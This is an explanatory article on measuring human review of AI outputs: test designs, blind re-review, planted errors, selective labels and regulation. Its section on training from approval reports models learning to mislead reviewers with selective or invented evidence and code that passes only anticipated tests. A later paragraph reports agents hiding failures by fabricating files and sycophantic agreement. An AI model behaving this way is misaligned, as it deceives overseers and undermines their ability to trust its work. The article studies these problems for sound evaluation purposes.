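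Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions. Its total is not an error rate, because it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and the millions of filings that have none. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI models and tools, though the recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

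Peer reviewers miss invented references too. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

### When approval is also the training signal

Developers train many language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). This makes the models more likely to give answers that people approve of. If people can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both get the same reward.

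Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. They approve 66 per cent of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that reviewers accept 60 per cent of them, the approval rate used to measure progress in training rises to 78 per cent, even though the model is no more accurate.

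Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after such training, with about three to ten minutes for each. The training made the model better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems. Some of the trained model's arguments used selective or invented evidence, and some of its programs passed the tests people thought of but failed others. The defects in those programs resemble the silent ones that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, but nobody had introduced them on purpose.

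Later research has also found that people sometimes like AI responses that do not serve them well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), cites work in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. In another study it cites, people favourably rated conversations with the chatbot Claude that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. A third found that agents sometimes hid a failure by substituting sources or fabricating files. These findings make the concern more plausible, but unlike the study by Wen and colleagues, they do not isolate the effect of training models on human approval.

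Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers' fatigue could make the problem worse. They describe a potential loop in which a tired user approves a confident summary without reading the details, the developer's system records the approval as a success, and training then favours summaries that are easy to skim. They have not measured this loop in a product. They recommend that developers guard against it by auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people reviewed the work.

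### How much of the checking can be automated

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies currently build and deploy agents damages the oversight meant to make them safe. The user must pursue her own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and results. The product shows her what the agent is doing but does little to help her track what matters. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill she needs to judge it, so that, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made the same argument about control-room operators.

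The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's testers became much less likely to block a dangerous command as requests accumulated. Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about long-term effects partly on people's own reports and on an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Dissanayake's programmers, however, got better at review over a single session. This may be because they had varied tasks and saw their results, whereas Anthropic's testers answered one routine prompt after another.

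Software could do much of the checking and leave people only the cases that need them. Several of the findings above support this. Failing tests alerted programmers to visible defects, and the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers developers a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records. It would spare lawyers the citation check that those in *Lacey* skipped.

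Automated checks could also use evidence already in an agent's records. In 72 per cent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent automated judge reading this evidence could have detected many of the errors. However, they did not run such judges, and they relied on an AI model to annotate the runs. They also looked only at failures, so the study doesn't measure how often such a judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

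Each kind of check misses some errors. The silent defects went undetected because the tests did not cover the requirement they broke. A citation service can confirm that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes concede points unnecessarily or drop good arguments from earlier filings, and recognising these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client.

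Naito objects more generally that an AI checker is itself fallible, so a person who relies on it to approve work certifies something that nobody has reviewed. This is a good reason to measure how often the checker misses errors. Human reviewers' misses should be measured too, because someone who blocks only one dangerous command in seven is also doing little reviewing.

The disagreement is narrower than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests. They recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and they want agents to finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. But they argue that better tools are not enough if the reviewer is exhausted, lacks the expertise, or has a manager who rewards volume.

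Users may also review larger units more carefully. Anthropic found that they reject 39 per cent of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors. Approving a good plan also does not guarantee good work, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

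## Testing people and machine together before deployment

The Anthropic study could count the dangerous commands that testers missed because the researchers had planted them. A company that is about to install invoice software can run a similar test, in which it knows the right value of every field before any money depends on the result. The test has to reproduce an ordinary working day as well as check the software:

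1. The company writes down what would count as success, such as an approved accuracy of 97 per cent, before anyone sees a result.
2. It draws a random sample of recent invoices, smudged scans included, and leaves out any that the supplier used to build or tune the software.
3. Two people who never see the software's output type the values from the PDFs separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Their values become the reference answers.
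4. The software processes the same invoices, and the company stores its output unchanged.
5. Clerks who will do the job review the output on the real screen, with the training, batch sizes and interruptions they will have at work. They also process some invoices without the software.
6. The company scores everything against the reference answers, and counts corrected errors and spoiled right answers separately.

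A test can easily fail to match the time pressure reviewers face at work. The law students who checked debt judgments, for example, had more than twice as long per case as the court's own attorneys.

The test measures machine-alone, unaided and approved accuracy on the same items. Comparing approved with unaided accuracy shows whether the software helps the clerk, and comparing approved with machine-alone accuracy shows whether her review improves on the software's output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that many experiments leave out the machine-alone result.

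Using the same items also makes the test much smaller. In the earlier example, review raised accuracy from 95 to 96.05 per cent. To estimate that gain to within half a percentage point (with 95 per cent confidence, as in the calculations below), the company needs about 4,500 fields if it scores the same ones before and after review, or about 13,000 for each figure if it uses different ones.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer 33 guidelines for randomised trials of people using AI, built on a standard framework of four kinds of validity plus a principle on transparency and repeatability. Two kinds are especially relevant here: internal validity, meaning whether the software caused the difference between the results, and external validity, meaning whether the difference would hold for other clerks, invoices and working days.

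### Comparing work with and without the machine

A clerk can't read the same invoice for the first time both with and without the software's answer, so every comparison of aided and unaided work involves a compromise.

| Design | What happens | Main risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Some clerks work with the software and others without it | One group may be more skilled |
| Crossover | Each clerk does both, with a gap between sessions | She may remember items or carry habits over |
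| Before and after | She answers, sees the software's answer, and can revise her own | Answering first may change how she treats the software's answer |

Using separate groups prevents clerks' experience in one condition from affecting their performance in the other. But clerks differ in accuracy, so even randomly assigned groups will differ by chance, and groups formed without random assignment can differ more. Suppose clerks' unaided accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. Two randomly assigned groups of 20 could differ by 2.5 points before anyone uses the software, which is more than twice the gain from review in the example.

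A crossover compares each clerk with herself, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Half the clerks should start with the software and half without it, because people get better with practice and worse when tired. A gap of several weeks between the two rounds helps them forget the items. The company can avoid the memory problem by splitting the invoices in half. Each clerk then does one half with the software and the other without it, while a colleague does the reverse. Neither arrangement prevents habits from carrying over. A clerk who has spent a week approving pre-filled fields may type less carefully the week after.

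Asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice is the design that takes the fewest resources, and it records the first answers needed to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. However, a clerk who looks at an invoice twice may catch her own mistake, and the test would wrongly count that correction as an effect of the software's advice. A control group that gets a second look but no advice would show how often this happens.

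The design also tests a person-first workflow, which may give different results from a pre-filled form, so a company that plans to use pre-filled fields should test with them. In two experiments on legal judgments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that participants who judged before seeing wrong AI support were more accurate than those who judged after seeing it. That comparison used the first group's initial judgments, so it shows that wrong advice reduces accuracy, but not that answering first protects the final decision. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not protect the final decision. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in the first legal experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had a larger sample and more trials.

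### Why readers and cases are both samples

Radiologists have a standard design for this kind of test, the *multi-reader, multi-case study*. Several radiologists ("readers") each interpret the same set of cases with and without the software, usually as a crossover. A hospital wants to know what will happen with other radiologists and patients, so the analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations.

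Ten readers and 60 cases produce 600 readings in each condition, but these are not 600 independent pieces of evidence. If one case has an obvious tumour, all ten readers will probably find it, and if one reader distrusts software, she will probably distrust it on all 60 cases. In a simplified form, the uncertainty in the average effect of the software is

variance = v(readers) ÷ R + v(cases) ÷ C + v(rest) ÷ (R × C)

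where R is the number of readers, C is the number of cases, and each v measures how much the software's effect varies from that source. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between readers, 20 between cases, and 45 from everything else. With ten readers and 60 cases, the margin of error is about 6.9 points. An analyst who treated the 600 readings as independent would report 4.0 points, and might announce an improvement that was only chance.

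The formula also helps decide whether to spend money on more readers or more cases. Doubling the readers to 20 would reduce the margin to 6.1 points, while doubling the cases to 120 would reduce it to 5.4. With other numbers, adding readers could be the better choice. But a test with a single reader describes only that reader, however many cases she reviews. Too few items is also a problem, even with many reviewers. In the experiment with planted programming defects, some defects were so much harder to fix than others that a test with only one of them would have been badly misleading.

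### How many errors a test needs

The correction rate is expensive to measure because only the machine's errors count towards it. The number of errors needed to estimate a rate c to within a margin m is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

For a correction rate of 40 per cent and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0025, or about 369 errors. If the software gets 5 per cent of fields wrong, the clerks have to review about 7,400 fields to find that many. At a 1 per cent error rate, they would have to review almost 37,000.

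Even these figures are too low, because the formula treats every error as an independent trial, but some clerks catch far more than others. Suppose clerks' true correction rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 clerks, the margin can't fall below about 6.6 points, however many errors each one sees. The company needs about 1,080 errors with 50 clerks, or 22 each, and about 510 with 100 clerks. This calculation assumes that each clerk sees different errors. If they all see the same ones, the variation between errors also adds to the margin.

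Testers therefore add errors, either by selecting items that the machine got wrong or by altering right outputs by hand. But they still need many right outputs to measure the wrong-override rate. When the machine alone is 95 per cent accurate, misjudging the correction rate by 5 points shifts the estimate of approved accuracy by only a quarter of a point, while misjudging the wrong-override rate by half a point shifts it by nearly twice as much. To measure a wrong-override rate of 1 per cent to within half a point, the company needs about 1,500 right fields. Adding the 369 wrong fields brings the total to roughly 1,900, a quarter of the original number, with about a fifth of them wrong.

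To estimate the approved accuracy it can expect, the company has to put the two measured rates and the software's real accuracy into the formula. It can't use the share of approved fields that are correct in this test, because the test contains more errors than the software really makes.

### How added errors change the reviewers

That correction works only if the clerks behave in the test as they would at work. People find common targets more reliably than rare ones, so a clerk who meets an error in every fifth field will probably check more carefully than one who meets an error in every twentieth. Suppose a clerk corrects 60 per cent of errors in the test but 40 per cent at work, and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of right fields in both. The test would predict an approved accuracy of 97.05 per cent, but the actual figure would be 96.05 per cent. She may also reject more right fields in the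 test than at work, which would make the prediction too low. A company can check for both effects by giving some clerks a realistic mix of right and wrong fields and comparing their rates with those of the other clerks.

Which errors the testers add also matters. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that kept the number of errors the same and varied their pattern. Forty-six lay people in Britain decided from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. After answering, they saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own.

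Each participant worked with two AIs. One had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned from data with *class imbalance*, meaning that some answers (here, dengue) were much more common than others. The first was 82 per cent accurate on new cases and the second 73 per cent. But the researchers drew 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each, so both were right half the time in the study.

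| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (adopting right advice) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping right first answers) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The same people relied on the two AIs very differently, even though the AIs' visible accuracy was the same. This shows that a tester who picks errors by hand partly determines the result, so errors drawn at random from the machine's real mistakes are safer than invented ones. It doesn't show what happens when testers make errors more frequent, because the frequency never changed.

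Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's bias towards dengue and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. That can't be the whole explanation, since participants with the dengue-heavy AI adopted only 12 per cent of the right advice but still abandoned a quarter of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, although it was far more common in the test cases. It was sensible for a participant to reject a dengue diagnosis based on that description, but the score counted this as under-reliance if the AI was right.

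The experiment also exposed a weakness of the before-and-after design. As participants worked with the dengue-heavy AI, they chose dengue more often even in their first answers, and with the balanced AI they chose it less often. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that first answers no longer reliably measure unaided accuracy once people have seen enough advice.

### When only some decisions reveal the outcome

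A reviewer can look up the right amount on an invoice, but some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether the decision was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work for a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved an application that the software would have refused, the company later saw whether the borrower repaid, but if the officer refused one that the software would have approved, there was no loan to repay and the company couldn't tell who was right. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

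When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the police arrest that person again, but when the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened without it. An evaluation of only the released defendants would miss every unnecessary demand for bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, proposes a method that avoids part of the problem by randomising which cases come with a recommendation. The judge still makes every decision. Because the groups are random, both should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of those people either goes free or gets unnecessary bail. So if the number who go free and stay out of trouble rises by five, the number who get unnecessary bail must have fallen by five, even though nobody can identify the people who got it.

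With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 570 | 575 | +5 |
| Released, new arrest | 180 | 165 | −15 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |

The judge makes 15 fewer releases that lead to an arrest and five fewer unnecessary demands for bail, so the recommendation prevents 20 wrong decisions in 1,000. The total number of wrong decisions in each group remains unknown. If unnecessary bail counts ℓ times as much as a release that leads to an arrest, then

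change in harm = change in releases with a new arrest − ℓ × change in releases without one

D'Amour points out that this combines two figures evaluators already use: the share of people approved and the share who are approved and then fail.

The method requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so a judge who tells a defendant about the score could spoil the comparison. It also assumes that cases do not affect one another. A judge who sees scores in half her cases might start applying the same reasoning to the other half, which would hide some of the effect. To reduce this concern, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests.

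For the machine alone, the method gives a range for accuracy. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge demanded bail and the software would have recommended release. The software was right in all of these cases if everyone would have stayed out of trouble, and wrong in all of them if everyone would have been arrested. Combining data from both groups of the trial narrows the range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment produces a risk score based on age and criminal history, which a fixed formula turns into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration rather than the final result.

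By the counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases without seeing it and 24.5 per cent after seeing it. Yet the share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 per cent without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it. The recommendation somewhat influenced the judge but had no significant effect on how often the decisions were wrong.

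The software alone would have required cash bail from about 36 per cent of defendants, and it produced more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that it was less accurate, but this depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. With new arrests as the outcome, the judge was clearly preferable only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to an arrest. If the two count equally, the comparison is inconclusive. For violent crime, the threshold in the preprint is much lower, at 0.35. The software was not clearly preferable at any weighting they tried.

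They also looked for cases in which seeing the recommendation would help the judge. They found a small group of cases with many risk factors, and showing the recommendation only in those cases would lower the error rate by about one percentage point. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge. It dates from 2024 and received only the information behind the risk score, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a newer model could do with the full case file.

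### What regulators require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias and requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. A test like the one described above would be good evidence of effective oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require one or set a minimum approved accuracy. Article 15 covers accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must declare the accuracy of the AI system, which is closer to machine-alone accuracy than to approved accuracy.

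The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article sets no minimum accuracy for the two people, and they could make the same mistake if both start from the match the system suggests.

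Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where managers set workloads and choose reviewers. That organisation must assign reviewers with the necessary skills, but it has no matching duty on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

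Those standards are late, and the European Union cites the delay in its July 2026 regulation amending the Act. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the rules for uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set a later date for AI in products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. It has appendices on validating a device's performance and evaluating its usability. Henry and Forton (2026), of the consultancy Emergo by UL, say the guidance covers usability for the "human-AI team", including risks in use and screen design. Emergo by UL describes it as still a draft but a good indication of the FDA's current thinking. Its recommendations are not binding,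 so it does not require anyone to measure approved accuracy.

On 29 May 2026, the FDA issued broader final guidance to clarify what manufacturers should submit about human factors, meaning how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). A usability test can show that doctors understand an on-screen warning without measuring how many wrong diagnoses they approve.

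Binding US rules for some kinds of radiology software require evidence that the software improves the performance of the people who read the images. The evidence compares readers with and without the software, so the software can pass even if it would be more accurate alone than the readers using it.

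## Measuring the accuracy of approved outputs in daily use

Once the invoice software is in use, the company no longer has a set of right answers to score it against. The company has a log, some complaints from suppliers, and any outputs it decides to check again.

For each field, the log needs at least the value the software suggested, the value that left the process, the name of the person who approved it, and the time. The software's version, its confidence score, and whether the clerk opened the PDF are also worth recording. Fields that skip review need an entry too, because otherwise they will be missing from every later calculation.

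A simple form overwrites the software's suggestion with the clerk's correction. Sysrev, a tool for screening research articles and extracting data from them, avoids this. According to Sysrev's *Prefill label answers with the Auto-labeler*, pre-filled answers become the human reviewer's labels when she saves them, but the software's original answers stay in the exported data.

Draft One, made by the police supplier Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Hundreds of American police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, investigated the product, the draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window. That meant nobody could tell afterwards which sentences the officer had written or how often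 officers corrected the software. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Some departments couldn't list the reports that had started as AI drafts, so they couldn't have drawn a random sample of them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could list them because it required a disclosure at the bottom of each one and could search for that wording. It found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months.

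In California, *Penal Code section 13663* now requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, and to record who used the AI and which footage it worked from. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a new setting that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default, and intermediate versions are still not saved. A department that turns it on will have the draft, the signed report and the footage, and can measure accuracy by comparing them. Fradella and White describe a test on a past case in which an officer compared the draft with the footage. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she said there had been no threats.

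### Indicators that make the software look better

The easiest figure to get from a log is the share of suggestions that reviewers leave unchanged. In the invoice example, the clerk edits 295 of 10,000 fields, so this share is 97.05 per cent even though the software is 95 per cent accurate. If she stopped checking, the share would rise to 100 per cent with no change in the software's accuracy.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes "edit analysis," in which the company compares drafts with the reports that officers submit to learn how accurate the drafts are. Passages that officers keep rewriting are a useful sign of problems in the drafts. But officers may leave a passage unchanged because it is accurate or because they didn't read it, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

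Forcing people to edit AI drafts doesn't solve the problem of over-reliance. Police departments can set Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, to make officers change a minimum share of the words, from 10 to 40 per cent, before they submit a report. Axon counts moved or deleted words as changes, so an officer can reach the threshold by rearranging a paragraph. Officers must also make changes when the draft is already accurate.

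The error does more damage when the company uses approved values as reference answers for choosing new software. Suppose a supplier offers software that never makes a mistake. It would score only 96.05 per cent against the values the clerk approved, because it would disagree with her on every field she got wrong. The old software, which makes 500 errors, would score 97.05 per cent, so the company would keep it.

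When the company trains new software on approved values, scattered misreadings may do little harm because the right answers outnumber them, but a consistent mistake is worse. If the old software always entered the total with tax and the clerk usually approved it, the new version will learn to do the same, and her approvals of its output will help train the version after that. The company can still train on approved values, but it should test the new software on fields that somebody has checked without seeing the software's value or the clerk's.

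### Checking a random sample again

In a *blind re-review*, a second person reads the amount in the PDF and types it into an empty box without seeing the approved value. A computer then compares the two. The company has to choose the fields at random, and it learns more if it samples accepted and edited fields separately, because an ordinary random sample of 700 fields would contain only about 21 that the clerk had edited.

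Suppose the company checks 600 accepted fields and 100 edited ones:

| | Fields in the log | Fields checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,705 | 600 | 18 | 291 |
| Edited | 295 | 100 | 32 | 94 |

Each accepted field in the sample represents about 16 fields in the log, and each edited field represents about three. Multiplying the errors in each group by its weight gives about 385 errors in 10,000 fields, or an approved accuracy of about 96.1 per cent. Without the weights, the company would count 50 errors in 700 fields and report 92.9 per cent. It might then wrongly conclude that its clerk was making the software's work worse.

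The uncertainty also depends on the weights. If Wₐ and Wₑ are the shares of accepted and edited fields in the log, eₐ and eₑ are the error rates in the two samples, and nₐ and nₑ are the sample sizes, then

variance = Wₐ² × eₐ(1 − eₐ) ÷ nₐ + Wₑ² × eₑ(1 − eₑ) ÷ nₑ

With these numbers, the 95 per cent interval for approved accuracy runs from roughly 94.8 to 97.5 per cent. The software's accuracy without review, 95 per cent, lies inside that interval, so the estimate is too imprecise to show that review improved accuracy. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the accepted fields, where 18 errors were found. To halve the margin of error, the company would have to check about four times as many accepted fields.

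There is a cheaper way to find out whether review helps, provided that the log kept the software's suggestions. In an accepted field, the approved value is the software's value, so review changed nothing. The whole effect of review is in the edited fields. Say that in the sample of 100, the clerk fixed 68 errors and spoiled 32 right values. The gain is then

0.0295 × (0.68 − 0.32) ≈ 1.06 percentage points

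with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.6 points. The sample that couldn't show an improvement when the company compared two accuracy figures shows one clearly when it looks only at what the clerk changed. Checking all 295 edited fields would give the gain for that batch exactly.

Finding out how many errors she misses takes more work. Her correction rate, estimated from the sample, is about 41 per cent, but because the estimate is based on those 18 errors, the true rate could be between about 32 and 56 per cent.

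If the second reader also makes mistakes, misreading 1 per cent of fields, she will add about six false errors to the 18 real ones. That would lower the estimated accuracy by about a point and hide the entire gain from review. A third person should therefore settle every disagreement without knowing which value came from whom. If the clerk and the second reader make the same error, it will still go unnoticed.

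### Checking only the suspicious cases

Checking only the fields that look suspicious can overstate the correction rate, though companies are often tempted to do it because it finds more errors per hour. Suppose the company rechecks the 295 edited fields and any payment a supplier complains about. Suppliers complain about 40 of the 300 errors that the clerk missed. Most of these are underpayments, since a supplier who receives 1,540 euros instead of 1,450 has less reason to complain. The company now knows of 240 software errors, of which the clerk fixed 200, so it calculates a correction rate of 83 per cent, when the clerk actually fixed 200 of 500 errors, or 40 per cent.

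This is *verification bias*, which arises when the chance that somebody checks a case depends on how it looked. It is a familiar problem in medicine. If doctors biopsy only the patients with positive scans, they never count most of the cancers that the scan missed, and the scan appears to miss very few.

The company can still check suspicious fields more heavily, as long as every field has some known chance of selection. If it checks every low-confidence field and one in 50 of the rest, each error it finds in the second group counts as 50 errors. When such errors are rare, the estimate will vary a lot between samples, but it won't be consistently too high or too low. The company doesn't know how likely an error is to lead to a complaint, so when one arrives, it should fix the payment and leave the error out of the estimate unless the field is also in the random sample.

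### Planting errors in live work

When software is accurate, a random sample of its output contains few errors, so the sample is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch them. Seeded errors give more information per check because the company knows where they are. Airports have tested security staff this way for decades with *Threat Image Projection* (TIP), which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag.

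In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport. The data covered 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fake items, which appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. When a screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. If it was, the system removes it and she has to examine the bag again, because she hasn't yet seen the real contents without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

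Buser and colleagues first asked how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They used *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90 per cent. That is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, call for at least 0.8. A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, gives the reliability r₂ of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

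r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Going from 100 fakes to 200 would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. An accounts manager who plants 20 errors a month for each clerk should be slow to rank the clerks, since one whose true correction rate is 40 per cent could easily catch anywhere from four to 12 of the 20.

The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who did better on the fakes also did better on these tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. A score on planted errors can therefore be good for comparing people, or the same people over time, and still overestimate the share of real errors they catch.

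Part of the reason is that TIP images can look artificial, even if the picture of the gun is good, because the software inserts it at random into a bag. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. In Britain, the defence company QinetiQ reviews the images for quality on behalf of the aviation authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. For invoices, the software's own past mistakes are more realistic than invented ones, just as in a test before deployment.

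Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted items. The detection rate at the airport rose over the four years. Experience, training and better recruitment may explain the rise, but so may familiarity with the fakes. The airport drew them from libraries of about 1,000 images each and had to replace only some of the images every year. The data weren't enough to separate these explanations. The rise also made the test less useful, since it is hard to tell screeners apart when nearly all of them do well. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 fakes per screener instead of 93, and over half of the screeners hadn't seen that many. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent.

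They also warn that a screener who only sees fake bombs may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no fake. Covert tests with real objects help to counter this.

The airport's data had another gap, which matters more for invoices. The data showed how many fakes the screeners found but not how often they raised a false alarm, because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those with too much liquid. A clerk who rejects half of everything would catch many planted errors. To measure her wrong-override rate as well, the company needs fields it knows are correct, which it can take from earlier blind re-reviews.

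Draft One has a setting that also plants errors, but these are absurd sentences, which the officer must remove before he can submit the report. One of Axon's examples is about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer can find that sentence by skimming, but to find the false claim about threats to the woman's life, he would have to compare the draft with the footage or remember what she said.

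The setting is also a poor way to measure how carefully officers review reports. The activity log that Axon describes records requests for a draft, signatures and changes to the settings, but not failed attempts to submit a report that still contains a planted sentence. A department therefore can't tell how many officers missed one at first, only that every planted sentence was eventually removed, which the software guarantees anyway. Logging failed attempts would at least show how many reports officers tried to submit without reading them.

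Few departments may have wanted even this feature. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that most agencies said they wouldn't use it.

Absurd planted errors are safer because nobody will believe them if they get out. A planted claim about a threat would be a much better test, but it could end up in a prosecution if the officer missed it. Police reports matter a great deal in court because nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas and the report is often the main account of what happened. Blocking submission until the planted error is removed reduces the risk, but software can fail. EFF reports that, at least three times, a bug let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards against submitting unread reports.

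Anyone who plants realistic errors therefore needs a way to remove them that doesn't depend on the reviewer. The company can keep a list of every planted field and hold those invoices back from payment until the list is empty. After the company restores the software's original value, the clerk has to look at the field again, just as the screener has to look at the bag again, because that value may be wrong and no one has reviewed it. Where even a short delay could hurt someone, as with an urgent message to a patient, it is safer to plant errors in invented cases whose outputs won't be used.

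### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Blind re-review treats the second reading as correct once a third person has settled any disagreements. This is reasonable for an amount on an invoice, but in a long contract or a large code change, the second reader will miss errors too. The overlap between the errors each reader finds can still give an estimate of how many remain. Biologists developed this method, called *capture and recapture*, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

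Suppose two lawyers separately check the same set of approved contracts. The first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second lawyer found half of the first one's errors. If she is equally likely to find any error, she also found half of all the errors, so there must be about 40:

estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number found by both = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

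Together, the two lists contain 32 different errors, which leaves about eight that are on neither list. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and the total could be anywhere from 32 to about 48. Somebody also has to confirm that each listed item is a real error, because false alarms rarely appear on both lists and so raise the estimate.

The method depends on the two checks being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the contracts contain another 20 errors that neither lawyer would notice, because both misunderstand the same rule. The two lists and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the true total is 60, and 28 errors remain instead of eight. A specialist in that rule might find them, but more lawyers with the same training would not. The estimate can also be too high if one lawyer concentrates on dates and the other on prices, because they will find few of the same errors.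 Shared blind spots are so common that it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

Seeded errors allow a similar calculation with only one checker, because the planted errors serve the same purpose as the marked fish. If a lawyer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, she is catching 60 per cent. If she also catches 24 real errors, the estimated total of real errors is 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40 again. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. At the airport the planted items were easier to find, and if the same is true in the contracts, they contain more than 40 real errors.

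### Watching for changes over time

A company that measures approved accuracy once will have an outdated figure before long. The supplier updates the software, new invoice layouts arrive, experienced clerks leave, and those who stay may get better or stop looking. The acceptance rate is a poor warning of any of this. It would rise from 97 to about 98 per cent if the software improved, but also if the clerk caught half as many errors as before:

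| | Acceptance rate | Approved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 97.05% | 96.05% |
| Software improves from 95% to 97.5% accuracy | 98.03% | 97.53% |
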